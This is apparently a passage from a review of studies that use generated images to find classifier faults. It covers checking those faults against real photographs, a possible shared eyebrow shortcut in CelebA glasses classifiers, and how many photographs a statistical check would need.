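The most direct way to confirm a fault is to look for it in real images. Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for situations in which their classifier had failed, such as flies on flowers, and found similar failures in real photographs, so the faults were not just products of the image generator. A web search can't measure how common the faults are, though, because it doesn't return a random sample of what a camera would record.

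Neither Mimicry's evaluation nor the truncation study includes such a check, and Detect used real test photographs only to measure overall accuracy. One of Detect's findings would be fairly easy to check. Chen and colleagues found that their glasses classifier responded to eyebrow height, and Luo and colleagues found theirs sensitive to bushy eyebrows. Both groups trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA, so the classifiers may well share a shortcut. But both groups used StyleGAN2 models trained on the same collection of portraits. If those generators subtly change the area around the eyes whenever they change the eyebrows, the two studies could have made the same mistake.

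CelebA has labels for both glasses and bushy eyebrows, so a tester could take real photographs of people without glasses and compare the classifier's logits for those with and without bushy eyebrows. The two groups should have similar proportions of men and women, since eyebrow thickness and glasses may both vary with gender. Comparing logits requires far fewer photographs than counting errors. If the error rates were 0.3 percent in one group and 0.6 percent in the other, the tester would need about 8,000 photographs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by counting errors.
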